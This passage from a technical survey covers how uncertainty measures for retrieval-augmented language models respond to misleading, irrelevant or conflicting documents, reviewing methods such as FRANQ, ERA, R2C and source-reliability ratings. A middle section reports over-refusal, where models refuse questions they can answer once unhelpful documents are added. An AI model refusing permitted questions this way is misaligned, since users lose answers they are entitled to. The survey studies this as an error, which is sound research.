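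Julka tested GPT-4o-mini on six sets of questions. With ordinary passage retrieval, 59% of the wrong answers showed no disagreement across five samples, compared with 42% for a system that retrieves from a graph of entities and their relations. The rates varied widely between question sets and were high for yes/no questions, where chance agreement is common. On one set, 68% of the errors under ordinary retrieval still showed no disagreement after 20 samples.

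These unanimous errors can come from the model's memory as well as from bad documents. In a stress test, Julka turned off the graph system's fallback searches and found 130 unanimous errors on one question set. In 110 of them, the search found nothing and the model answered from memory. In the other 20, it found coherent material about the wrong thing. The 110 are reasons to doubt the model's memory and the 20 are reasons to doubt the sources, but the disagreement score was zero for all 130.

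Low entropy is also a poor guide to which document to trust. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times, using a different retrieved passage each time, and kept the answer with the lowest entropy. Average word overlap with the reference answer rose to 0.515, from 0.477 when the model always used the top-ranked passage. But the rule picked a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than a random choice would have (28.9%). Average entropy was lower for misleading passages (1.22) than for the rest (1.33). Better search did not solve the problem, because stronger retrieval systems tended to return more misleading passages.

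The model's own guess can determine which documents it is given. HyDE, a retrieval method, has the model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for similar texts. On one task in the benchmark *URAG* (2026), retrieving more documents with HyDE made the model more confident without significantly changing its performance, probably because the documents supported the answer it was already going to give.

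Entropy can also be too high. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied induction heads, which are components that copy patterns from earlier in the text. Disabling these heads made correct answers less likely and raised entropy, so they evidently help a model use its documents. But they also activate "entropy neurons", which spread probability more evenly over the possible next words, so a correct answer copied from a document can look uncertain.

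### The five axioms

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) propose five axioms for how a good uncertainty measure should respond to a document. Each axiom compares the uncertainty of the model's answer without the document and with it. Their main example is the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

| Axiom | Closed-book answer | Document | Answer with document | Uncertainty should |
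|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Names Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Names Old Trafford | Wembley | Rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Names Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Names Old Trafford | Wembley | Rise |
| 5 | Either | Irrelevant | Unchanged | Stay about the same |

Soudani and colleagues justify axioms 1, 2 and 5 by intuition. They derive axioms 3 and 4 from the principle that a false answer should have higher uncertainty than a true one. They also assume that the document is true and does not contradict itself.

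The researchers tested seven uncertainty measures, including predictive and semantic entropy, on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used about 3,000 questions each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA, and sampled ten answers per question. They retrieved documents with BM25, which matches keywords, with Contriever, which matches learned representations of meaning, and with BM25 plus a second model that reordered the results. They also supplied documents known to be relevant, and used random documents as irrelevant ones.

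The table shows the average semantic entropy for Llama 2 on PopQA, before and after the model saw a document. (These are estimates on their own scale, so they are not comparable with the values in the Paris example.)

| Axiom | Entropy should | With Contriever's documents | With a relevant Wikipedia summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 | 4.68 → 3.11 |
| 2 | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 | 4.39 → 4.11 (not significant) |
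| 3 | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 | 4.88 → 3.05 |
| 4 | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 | 4.83 → 3.69 |

Entropy generally fell when documents were supplied, including in cases where it should have risen. The measures satisfied axioms 1 and 3 in most tests, but this is weak evidence that they respond to whether a document supports the answer, since a measure that fell whenever the prompt contained a document would satisfy both. In one exception, Llama 2's predictive entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.89 to 1.36 in the axiom 4 cases with Contriever, as it should.

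Across all PopQA questions, irrelevant documents lowered Llama 2's average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37. But where the answer stayed the same, which is the condition for axiom 5, entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer. Mistral satisfied axiom 5 on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

A weakness of the main test is that it sorts cases by comparing the model's answers with the reference answer, without checking what the document states. If a model was right without a document and wrong with one, the case counts under axiom 4, which presumes that the document supported the right answer. But a document from an ordinary search engine may have misled the model. Soudani and colleagues also ran a version in which a classifier compared the document with the answers, and axioms 2 and 4 failed there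 too.

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 models on questions that they answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, as in axiom 1. The documents significantly raised all three models' confidence on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but did not significantly raise any model's confidence on Natural Questions. This comparison does not cover cases where a document contradicts the answer.

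### What the correction gains, and what it assumes

Soudani and colleagues correct a score by multiplying it by

*k*₄ − (*k*₁*E* + *k*₂*R*₁ + *k*₃*R*₂)

*E* measures whether the answers with and without the document have the same meaning. *R*₁ measures how well the document supports the closed-book answer, and *R*₂ measures how well it supports the new answer. All three run from 0 to 1. In the best version, which uses the fact-checking model MiniCheck for the support scores, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.05, *k*₃ is 0.90 and *k*₄ is 1.20.

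The multiplier is 0.20 if the document fully supports an unchanged answer and 0.30 if the model switches to an answer that the document supports. It is 1.15 in the cases covered by axioms 2 and 4, where the document contradicts the final answer. The correction therefore depends mostly on whether the document supports the answer.

On the test questions, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 with Contriever from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-open, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. Many cases still failed Axiom 2, because raising a score by 15% often isn't enough to undo the fall that the document caused. The share of cases that satisfied the axiom rose from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA, but it slipped from 34% to 33% on NQ-open and stayed at 32% on PopQA.

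The gains depend on the documents being mostly true, because otherwise their support is a poor sign that an answer is correct. In the misprinted history example, suppose the raw uncertainty is the same for 1897 and 1907. The correction multiplies that uncertainty by 0.30 if the model switches from 1907 to the misprinted 1897, and by 1.15 if it keeps the right answer, so the true answer gets almost four times the uncertainty of the false one.

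The axioms cause this problem because they treat every document as true, so they cannot express doubt about a source. This is equivalent to setting the source's reliability *r* to 1 in the earlier formula for combining memory with a source. Suppose a document falsely names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium, and the model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley. The document contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, so under axiom 3 uncertainty should fall.

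*NOVA* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption. If any retrieved passage supports a wrong answer, the model should give its closed-book answer with its closed-book confidence, because it cannot reliably determine which outside evidence is correct. This amounts to setting *r* to 0.5, so the documents have no effect. The rule protects a model that knows about Old Trafford. But if a club has moved since the model was trained and the documents disagree about where it plays, the rule preserves the outdated answer. To work in both situations, a rule needs an estimate of how reliable the source is.

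Liu and colleagues also found that asking a model to state its confidence has similar problems to measuring entropy. They gave models a correct passage, then added two false ones. The average stated confidence stayed about the same, but the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a DeepSeek model. When the added passages were irrelevant rather than false, the models became more confident.

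### Confident errors from misleading context

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (first released in 2025), Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied how a model's uncertainty changes when a document turns a right answer into a wrong one. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading contexts. Three models, Fanar 1 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered each question 15 times with no context, with correct context and with misleading context. The researchers classed a model as mostly correct on a question if more than 60% of its answers were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

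They did not measure entropy over answers. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). For the *K* highest logits *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, it is

EU = *K* / Σ (*a*ₖ + 1)

High logits count as strong evidence, so they give low epistemic uncertainty (EU). Adding the same amount to every logit would lower EU but leave the probabilities, and so the entropy, unchanged. For each response, the researchers averaged the lowest token uncertainty scores, which come from its most confident parts.

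Correct context lowered uncertainty on questions that the models had mostly got wrong without it. When misleading context turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones, uncertainty stayed low and its distribution narrowed. This effect was strongest in Gemma and modest in Fanar. Uncertainty in gpt-oss-20B was relatively stable in the same situation, which Zhou, Medina and Chawla read as a sign of better calibration, but uncertainty that stays the same still doesn't indicate that the answer has become wrong.

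As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the prompt told the models to answer from the supplied sources, so a model could have low uncertainty about an answer without treating it as true.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained probes to detect wrong answers from the models' activations. On TruthfulQA, the best probe for Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.591 for the average log-probability of the response. They reported these comparisons for TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics questions, not for the questions with misleading contexts, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect errors that a document caused.

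### When irrelevant documents cause refusals

A bad document can also stop a model from answering. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) first asked a model each question repeatedly without documents to find out which ones it could answer from memory, then added documents. The unhelpful documents resembled the question in wording or topic but did not contain the answer, which makes them harder to dismiss than random text.

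Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B refused none of the questions it could answer. With ten unhelpful documents, it refused 35.5% of them, an error called over-refusal, and answered another 50.0% wrongly. Replacing one of the ten with a helpful document brought the refusals back to zero.

Whether these refusals are mistakes depends on what the user wants. If answers must come from the documents, refusing is correct when the documents don't contain the answer. In *I Don't Know* (2026), systems using a GPT model answered "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs with irrelevant context, and those using a Mistral model did so in all 120. But *Sufficient Context* (2024) found many cases in which models answered correctly despite insufficient context.

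Refusals also make entropy harder to interpret. If a model answers "I don't know" all ten times it is asked, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for ten identical correct answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that training models to refuse makes this worse by producing more confident refusals. Zhou, Huang and colleagues left refusals out when they first measured calibration, but on English questions the mean squared error of an entropy-based confidence score still rose from 0.126 without documents to 0.305 with ten unhelpful ones. When one of the ten documents was helpful, the error was 0.030.

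The researchers then compared two ways of training Qwen to refuse. R-tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong when given no documents. In-context fine-tuning also puts documents in the training examples. Overall accuracy in the table counts correct answers and appropriate refusals.

| Training | Over-refusal, ten unhelpful documents | Overall accuracy, ten unhelpful documents | Overall accuracy, one helpful and nine unhelpful |
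|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| In-context, unhelpful documents only | 27.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| In-context, helpful documents only | 0% | 40.0% | 82.7% |
| In-context, both, always answering | 0% | 43.0% | 82.0% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. Training with unhelpful documents worked better, because the model learned to answer the questions it could answer from memory and refuse the rest. The last two versions eliminated over-refusal by never refusing, even when they should have. Every kind of training reduced accuracy when a helpful document was present. After training with only unhelpful documents, the model sometimes refused even though the document contained the answer.

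With ten unhelpful documents, the two versions that never refused had slightly better calibrated confidence than the one that refused most sensibly, so better refusals did not always mean better calibration.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tested using measured uncertainty to decide when the model should refuse. When they applied a threshold to the untrained model's uncertainty with the ten unhelpful documents in its context, over-refusal was 77.0%. When they checked the model's closed-book uncertainty and how much the documents had changed it before deciding, over-refusal fell to 28.2% and overall accuracy rose from 43.7% to 52.3%.

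## How can the doubt be divided between documents and memory?

Comparing a model's uncertainty with and without documents improved its refusals, and similar comparisons may show whether its doubt comes from the documents or from its memory. FRANQ checks each claim against the documents and scores supported and unsupported claims differently. Information gain measures how much a document narrows the model's answers. ERA trains a model to make one estimate from the question alone and another from the question and its documents. R2C disturbs a model's search and checks whether the model still reaches the same answer.

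### FRANQ

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate the probability that each claim in an answer is true. They call a claim "faithful" if the documents support it. FRANQ's formula has one branch for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true given faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true given unfaithful)

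For an answer several sentences long, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the answer into single factual claims and finds the words that express each one.
2. AlignScore, a small language model trained to compare texts, scores how well the documents support the claim. This score, from 0 to 1, serves as P(faithful).
3. For the faithful branch, FRANQ multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to the claim's words with the documents in its context.
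4. For the unfaithful branch, FRANQ removes the documents and runs the model over the same words again. The model doesn't write a new answer. The product of the new probabilities shows how likely the claim is from memory alone.
5. Calibration turns each product into an estimated probability of truth, and the formula combines the two.

A passage often supports a claim only in part. One passage stated that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model wrote that this period was the best time to harvest them. AlignScore scored the passage's support for that claim at 0.61. More than 40% of claims in the long answers scored between 0.1 and 0.9, and FRANQ generally did worse when Fadeeva and colleagues rounded the scores to 0 or 1.

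Suppose the faithful branch gives a claim a 0.8 probability of being true and the unfaithful branch gives it 0.3. If P(faithful) is 0.9, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If P(faithful) is 0.1, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. The doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false, can be divided by branch in the same way. In the first case it is 0.25, with 0.18 from the faithful branch and 0.07 from the unfaithful one. In the second case it is 0.65, with 0.02 from the faithful branch and 0.63 from the unfaithful one.

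Calibration is necessary because a product of probabilities shrinks with every extra word, so a long claim can get a tiny score even if it is true. Fadeeva and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to claims already labelled true or false. If claims with raw scores near 0.001 are true 85% of the time, the function converts 0.001 to 0.85. In the main version of FRANQ, each branch has its own function, one fitted to faithful claims and the other to unfaithful claims.

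This reduced the calibration error for Llama 3B from 0.44 to 0.03 on long answers and from 0.64 to 0.07 on short ones. About 94% of the checkable claims in the long answers were true, so giving every claim a score of 94% would have done as well there. Picking out the false claims is a harder test.

### FRANQ's results on long and short answers

For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues used 76 questions with three Wikipedia passages each. They told the models to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge, so ordinary answers may mix the two in different proportions. For short answers, they used 1,000 test questions from each of four standard datasets, with five passages per question.

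The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting false claims. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score the share of claims that are false, about 0.06 for the long answers. "Best rival" means the best method that isn't a version of FRANQ.

| Model | Long answers, FRANQ | Long answers, best rival | Short answers, FRANQ | Short answers, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
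| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Gemma (4B for long, 12B for short) | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.496 | 0.474 |

FRANQ outperformed the other methods for two of the four models on long answers and for all four on short answers, though some of the margins are smaller than the reported errors. The results for long answers depend on very few false claims, roughly 25 for Llama 8B, and on how the method is calibrated. When the researchers fitted both functions to all the claims together, the score rose to 0.150 for Gemma but fell to 0.043 for Llama 8B, which is no better than chance.

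Removing the documents helped with long answers. Among Llama 3B's unsupported claims, the memory-only score had an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.585 for the next best measure. The memory-only score did poorly with short answers, scoring 0.602 compared with 0.807 for the best measure, so Fadeeva and colleagues left it out of the version for short answers. That version uses semantic entropy for faithful answers and, for unfaithful ones, a measure of how many different meanings appear among the sampled answers. The model generates all the samples with the documents in its context, so neither measure assesses its memory separately.

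### Where a claim came from, and whether its source is true

Fadeeva and colleagues assume that a claim the documents don't support came from the model's memory. It may instead come from a misread document, and a claim the documents do support may have come from memory. The formula can still give the right probability, because it needs only how often supported claims and unsupported claims are each true. But the formula's faithful and unfaithful branches don't separately measure doubt about the sources and doubt about the model's memory.

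Removing a document doesn't show whether a claim came from it or from the model's memory when both contain the same information. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model has also memorized this fact, its answer stays the same without the passage, and a method that scores passages by removing them will rate this one as unimportant.

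To test such methods, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context from three passages the model had trained on and three it had not. Four attribution methods failed to separate the two types of passage. The scores also changed with what the model had learned. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The labels aren't perfect, since a model may have learned the contents of a "new" passage in its original training, but that would only make the two types harder to tell apart in practice.

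FRANQ's other weakness is that it can give a high probability to a false claim repeated from a document. The faithful branch measures how certain the model is when it has the documents. This can catch a model that picks the wrong name out of a good passage, the error Fadeeva and colleagues designed it for, but not an error in the passage itself. Suppose the model repeats the local history's misprinted date for the bridge, 1897 instead of 1907. AlignScore might give 0.98, the faithful branch 0.9 and the memory-only branch 0.1. FRANQ would then estimate a 0.88 probability that 1897 is correct.

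Calibration adds some information about the documents. If 90% of the supported claims in the training data are true, the faithful branch's scores will average about 0.9. But that average describes the whole collection, as that model processes it. It gives no reason to trust the misprinted history less than an accurate book on the same subject, and it may no longer hold if the system switches from Wikipedia to web forums.

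Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ with false documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite half the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a different date or place. For this test, they replaced the measure in the faithful branch with the memory-only score, which they found most effective. FRANQ then scored 0.813 at detecting false answers, compared with 0.801 for the memory-only score alone and 0.780 for semantic entropy.

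This change lowers the estimate for 1897 in the bridge example from 0.88 to 0.1. The estimate would fall just as far if the history were right and the model's memory were wrong, so the change helps only when the memory is more reliable than the history.

### Information gain

A document can also be judged by its effect on the model's uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* treats any addition to a prompt as an experiment. The value of the experiment is its information gain, which is the amount by which it lowers the entropy of the answer. For a question *x*, possible answers *Y* and additional contexts *C*, this is

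*I* = H(*Y* | *x*) − the average of H(*Y* | *x*, *c*) over the contexts *c*

For a single document, the gain is the entropy without it minus the entropy with it. Experimenters can use the same formula to examine different causes of doubt by changing what they add. If clarifying the question brings a large gain, the question was ambiguous. A large gain from adding a document means the model was unsure of the answer without it.

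Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use the average gain as a "susceptibility score" for the subject of a question. Their "persuasion score" for a single context is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the answer distribution with the context from the answer distribution without it. They tested six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, with contexts such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz."

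Both scores respond to influence. Contexts that mentioned the subject had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that did not for 95–100% of the kinds of open question, depending on the model. In one model Du and colleagues examined closely, susceptibility scores were lower for familiar subjects. Persuasion scores agreed less closely with the model's visible behaviour. Contexts that made the model adopt their answer scored significantly higher for 59% of the kinds of open question and only 34% of the yes/no kinds.

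Neither score measures whether an answer is true. Suppose the bridge opened in 1907 and the model's only possible answers are 1907 and 1897. The table shows three documents and their effects, using natural logarithms.

| Document | Probability of 1907, before → after | Fall in entropy | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and memory is mostly right | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Misprinted, and memory is mostly right | 0.80 → 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
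| Correct, and memory is confidently wrong | 0.05 → 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.83 |

The misprint lowers entropy as much as the correct document does. In the last row, a true document helps the model a great deal but has a negative gain, because it replaces a confident error with an even split. The persuasion score is high for both the misprint and the correction, because each changes the model's probabilities a lot.

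*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests that the largest information gains reveal "shaky knowledge" in the weights. Information gain is therefore a better sign of doubt about memory than of doubt about sources, but it is incomplete because a model that is confidently wrong has little entropy to lose. Du and colleagues note that a model whose answers change often may show a large or small fall in entropy, depending on how confident it was without the context.

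Lin and colleagues call retrieval useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, the misprinted history counts as useful. Nguyen and colleagues' persuasion score measures movement towards a chosen answer, so an experimenter could use it to distinguish the misprint from the correct copy, but only by choosing the true answer as the target. That is possible in a laboratory, where the answers are known, but not for a user trying to find out the year.

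The approach also depends on which possible causes of uncertainty the experimenter thinks to vary. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that these must be chosen in advance, and that collecting the material to test them can take considerable resources. If every document in the experiment repeats the misprint, the gain will be large and the misprint will go undetected.

### ERA

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attempts the most direct division by adding two small output layers, or heads, to a language model. One head receives the model's activations for the question alone, and the other receives those for the question with the retrieved documents. Each head estimates which of four cases the question belongs to.

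The researchers use labelled questions to define the cases. An answer counts as known if the model answers correctly in all ten attempts without documents. The documents count as good if GPT-4o judges that they contain or imply the correct answer, and as noisy otherwise. Training then makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected responses less likely.

| Case | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
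|---|---|---|
| Known answer, good document | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Known answer, noisy document | The correct answer | Errors taken from the document; "I don't know" |
| Unknown answer, good document | The correct answer | Errors made with or without the document; "I don't know" |
| Unknown answer, noisy document | "I don't know" | Errors from either source; the correct answer |

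The last row rejects even the correct answer, because the model would have no basis for it and could only be guessing.

Each head assigns an amount of evidence *e*, rather than a plain probability, to each of the four cases. The total strength *S* is the sum of all the evidence plus 4 (one for each case). The belief in a case is *e* / *S*, and the remaining 4 / *S* is the uncertainty. For example, with evidence of 12, 2, 1 and 1, *S* is 20, the beliefs are 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the uncertainty is 0.20. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. The output therefore distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

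#### The conflict score

ERA then combines the cases into two groups, "supported" and "unsupported", and calculates how far the heads disagree. If *s* and *u* are the question-only head's beliefs in the two groups, and *s*′ and *u*′ are those of the head that receives the documents, the conflict score is

κ = *s* × *u*′ + *u* × *s*′

Suppose the question-only head has beliefs of 0.6 and 0.2, and the other head has 0.1 and 0.7. Then κ is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.44. If both heads have 0.6 and 0.2, κ is still 0.24, so a moderate score doesn't necessarily mean the heads disagree. If either head is completely uncertain, κ is zero.

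Shin and colleagues describe κ as a measure of conflict between the model's internal beliefs and the external evidence, but their grouping doesn't fit that description. "Supported" covers both cases with a good document, and "unsupported" covers both cases with a noisy one, so both heads estimate whether the retrieved text contains the right answer. The question-only head has not received that text and can only guess from the question whether the search succeeded. κ compares this guess with the other head's estimate, rather than comparing an answer from memory with an answer from a document.

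Training also gives both heads the same correct case for each question. If both learned to identify it perfectly, κ would be close to zero even when the model's memory contradicted the document.

A system could use the four cases to divide the doubt better, by reporting two figures side by side. The question-only head's belief in the two "known" cases is an estimate of whether memory is good enough, and the document head's belief in the two "good document" cases is an estimate of whether the source is good enough. ERA instead uses κ during training to give some examples more weight. The weight is 1 + κ × (1 − the document head's uncertainty), so a κ of 0.44 and an uncertainty of 0.20 give a weight of 1.35.

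#### ERA's results

Shin and colleagues tested ERA on three sets of questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing. ERA scored 0.545 with Qwen3 8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest rival, DTA, also trains a model on the four cases but without the two heads. It scored 0.465 and 0.524 with the same models.

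| Measure | Qwen3, DTA | Qwen3, ERA | Llama 3.1, DTA | Llama 3.1, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the answer is known and the document noisy | 38.0% | 60.6% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Correct when the answer is unknown and the document good | 31.9% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Refuses when neither has the answer | 47.6% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 75.9% |

Qwen3 improved at answering but refused less often when it should have, while Llama 3.1 improved mainly at refusing. Both models still failed to give the correct answer in more than half of the cases where only the document contained it.

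Removing the question-only head caused a large drop in the F1 score for refusals, which shows that the head helps but not that it does so by detecting conflict. Shin and colleagues also measured how far the two heads' predictions diverged. The divergence was 0.039 higher when only one of memory and document had the answer than when both or neither did, compared with 0.005 higher under ordinary training. These differences reflect whether the answer was available, not whether the sources conflicted, because a document can lack the answer without contradicting the model's memory.

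The "noisy" category also includes both passages about the wrong bridge and passages that give the wrong date for the right bridge. A reader can often reject irrelevant text by comparing it with the question, but needs other evidence to detect a false date. A model could therefore score well on noisy documents because it ignores irrelevant text, even if it is poor at detecting false statements.

### R2C

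Some systems search several times while answering a question, and each search depends on what the last one found. An early mistake can come from the search component or from the model that wrote the query. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces R2C for these systems, which disturbs the process and checks whether the answer stays the same.

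The system first answers the question normally. R2C then goes back to a randomly chosen step, makes one of three changes, and lets the system continue to a new answer:

- **Query paraphrasing** keeps the model's reasoning but rewords its search query, which may bring back different documents.
- **Critical rethinking** tells the model to treat the information found so far as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, and to write a new query on that basis.
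- **Answer validation** always applies to the last step. The model checks whether the documents support its answer and whether the answer fits the question, and it resumes searching if either check fails.

R2C repeats this ten times, and the confidence score is the share of the new answers that match the original. If seven match, the confidence is 0.7.

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C with Qwen2.5 7B on five search systems and three sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.767 for the best other method, which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. The disturbances widened the search, with R2C retrieving about 25 different documents per question, compared with about 15 for a method that started again each time. With GPT-4o-mini, R2C's average AUROC was 0.835, compared with 0.742 for the best other method.

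R2C is thus a good detector of wrong answers, but it doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Soudani and colleagues say they measure the combined effect of the different kinds of uncertainty and don't try to separate them. Two answers that both have a confidence of 0.7 may therefore need different remedies. If all three changed answers followed a reworded query, the result depends on which documents the search happens to find. If they followed answer validation, the model abandoned its answer when it checked it.

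A modified version of R2C could report which change had altered the answer. The researchers ran R2C with one type of change at a time, and the most useful type varied with the system and the questions. It was answer validation for the system Self-Ask and query paraphrasing for Search-R1 on one set of questions. These results show which change best exposes errors in general, but only a further experiment could show whether the changes identify the cause of a particular error. The changes overlap considerably, since a new query alters both the documents and the reasoning that follows from them.

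Even a perfect breakdown would measure fragility, which is different from doubt about the sources. If every history of the town copies the misprinted date, every reworded query will return 1897 and the confidence will be 1.

Taparia and colleagues tried to separate the causes of doubt by changing one thing at a time, in experiments without documents. They reworded each question five times to measure ambiguity, and sampled repeatedly to measure randomness. To measure gaps in knowledge, they compared five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned with different random seeds. On TriviaQA, disagreement between answers to the reworded questions predicted errors well, with AUROCs of 0.705 for Llama 3 8B and 0.761 for Gemma 3 27B. Disagreement between the five versions did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.498. The versions started from the same weights and may well have shared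 the same errors, so comparing them could miss the gaps in knowledge it was meant to measure. The researchers also warn that the causes interact, so their scores are not shares of a single total.

### What each method can assign to the source

The methods differ in what they can attribute to a document, and none of them covers everything that source doubt includes.

| Method | What it can attribute to memory | What it can attribute to the documents | What it misses |
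|---|---|---|---|
| FRANQ | In long answers, how likely a claim is with the documents removed | Whether they support the claim | A false document that supports a false claim |
| Information gain | How unsettled the answer was beforehand | How far they narrow the answers | Whether they narrow them towards the truth |
| ERA | Whether the model can answer without documents | Whether they are likely to contain the right answer | Whether a poor document is false or merely irrelevant |
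| R2C | Nothing separately | Nothing separately | Errors that every search repeats |

ERA's entries describe what its heads could output, because its conflict score discards the memory estimate. The document estimate is the closest of these measures to source doubt, because the training labels record whether each document contained the correct answer. However, its accuracy is limited by the clues the model finds in the text, so it can miss an error such as a misprinted date, which looks like any other date.

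Better calculations with the same measurements won't divide the doubt between a document and the model's memory. For example, a model might be asked for the date of a bridge in each of two towns. In both cases, its closed-book answer is 1907 with a probability of 0.8. It then reads a history that gives 1897, and answers 1897 with a probability of 0.9. In one town the history is right and the model learned an old error, while in the other the history contains a misprint. The answers, probabilities and degree of support are identical in both cases, so any score calculated from them must be too. Labelled examples can show which situation is more common, which gives a sensible average, but telling the two towns apart requires evidence from outside the comparison, such as how accurate the history is on other dates or an independent document about the bridge.

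## How can the reliability of a source be estimated?

The reliability of a document's source is one kind of outside evidence about the document. Intelligence agencies have to judge how reliable their informants and sensors are, and under their rules they rate a source separately from how confident they are in a conclusion.

### How intelligence analysts rate sources

In the US, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information and the source's access, motives and possible bias. They must also explain the uncertainty in their own judgments, in terms of likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and the directive fixes the vocabulary, so that "likely" means 55–80%. Confidence is how strong the basis for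 the judgment is. For example, an analyst who has tested a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The separation is incomplete because ODNI allows source quality to affect an analyst's confidence. A low confidence level could therefore reflect poor sources or weak reasoning, and the reader needs the source description to tell which.

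NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a manual of intelligence procedures, uses the Admiralty Code, which gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (fully credible) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the evaluator can't judge.

The newsletter pangearesearch explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* that a B2 report comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has confirmed it independently. NATO tells evaluators to choose the letter, which rates the source, separately from the number, which rates the report, so that a good reputation doesn't make an unlikely report look credible. If a usually reliable history gives a date for a bridge that contradicts the town archive, that date might be rated B5.

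Source doubt depends on both ratings. The code also distinguishes an unreliable source (E) from an unknown one (F), whereas a single reliability of 0.5 could describe either a source that is wrong half the time or one that nobody has checked.

*Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project at the Laboratory of Analytic Sciences, links ICD 203 to retrieval-augmented generation. It explores how a system could convey both uncertainty about its documents and the model's confidence in the answer it builds from them. Such a system needs a way to rate the documents.

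### Estimating reliability from agreement

The simplest method assigns a rating to each type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed reliability score for its source type. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. The method needs labels that identify the poor sources, and it can't distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one.

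RA-RAG, which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimates a separate reliability for each source without human fact-checkers. It groups the documents by source, which might be a news site or a single social media account, and then answers a question as follows:

1. The model answers once per source, using only that source's documents.
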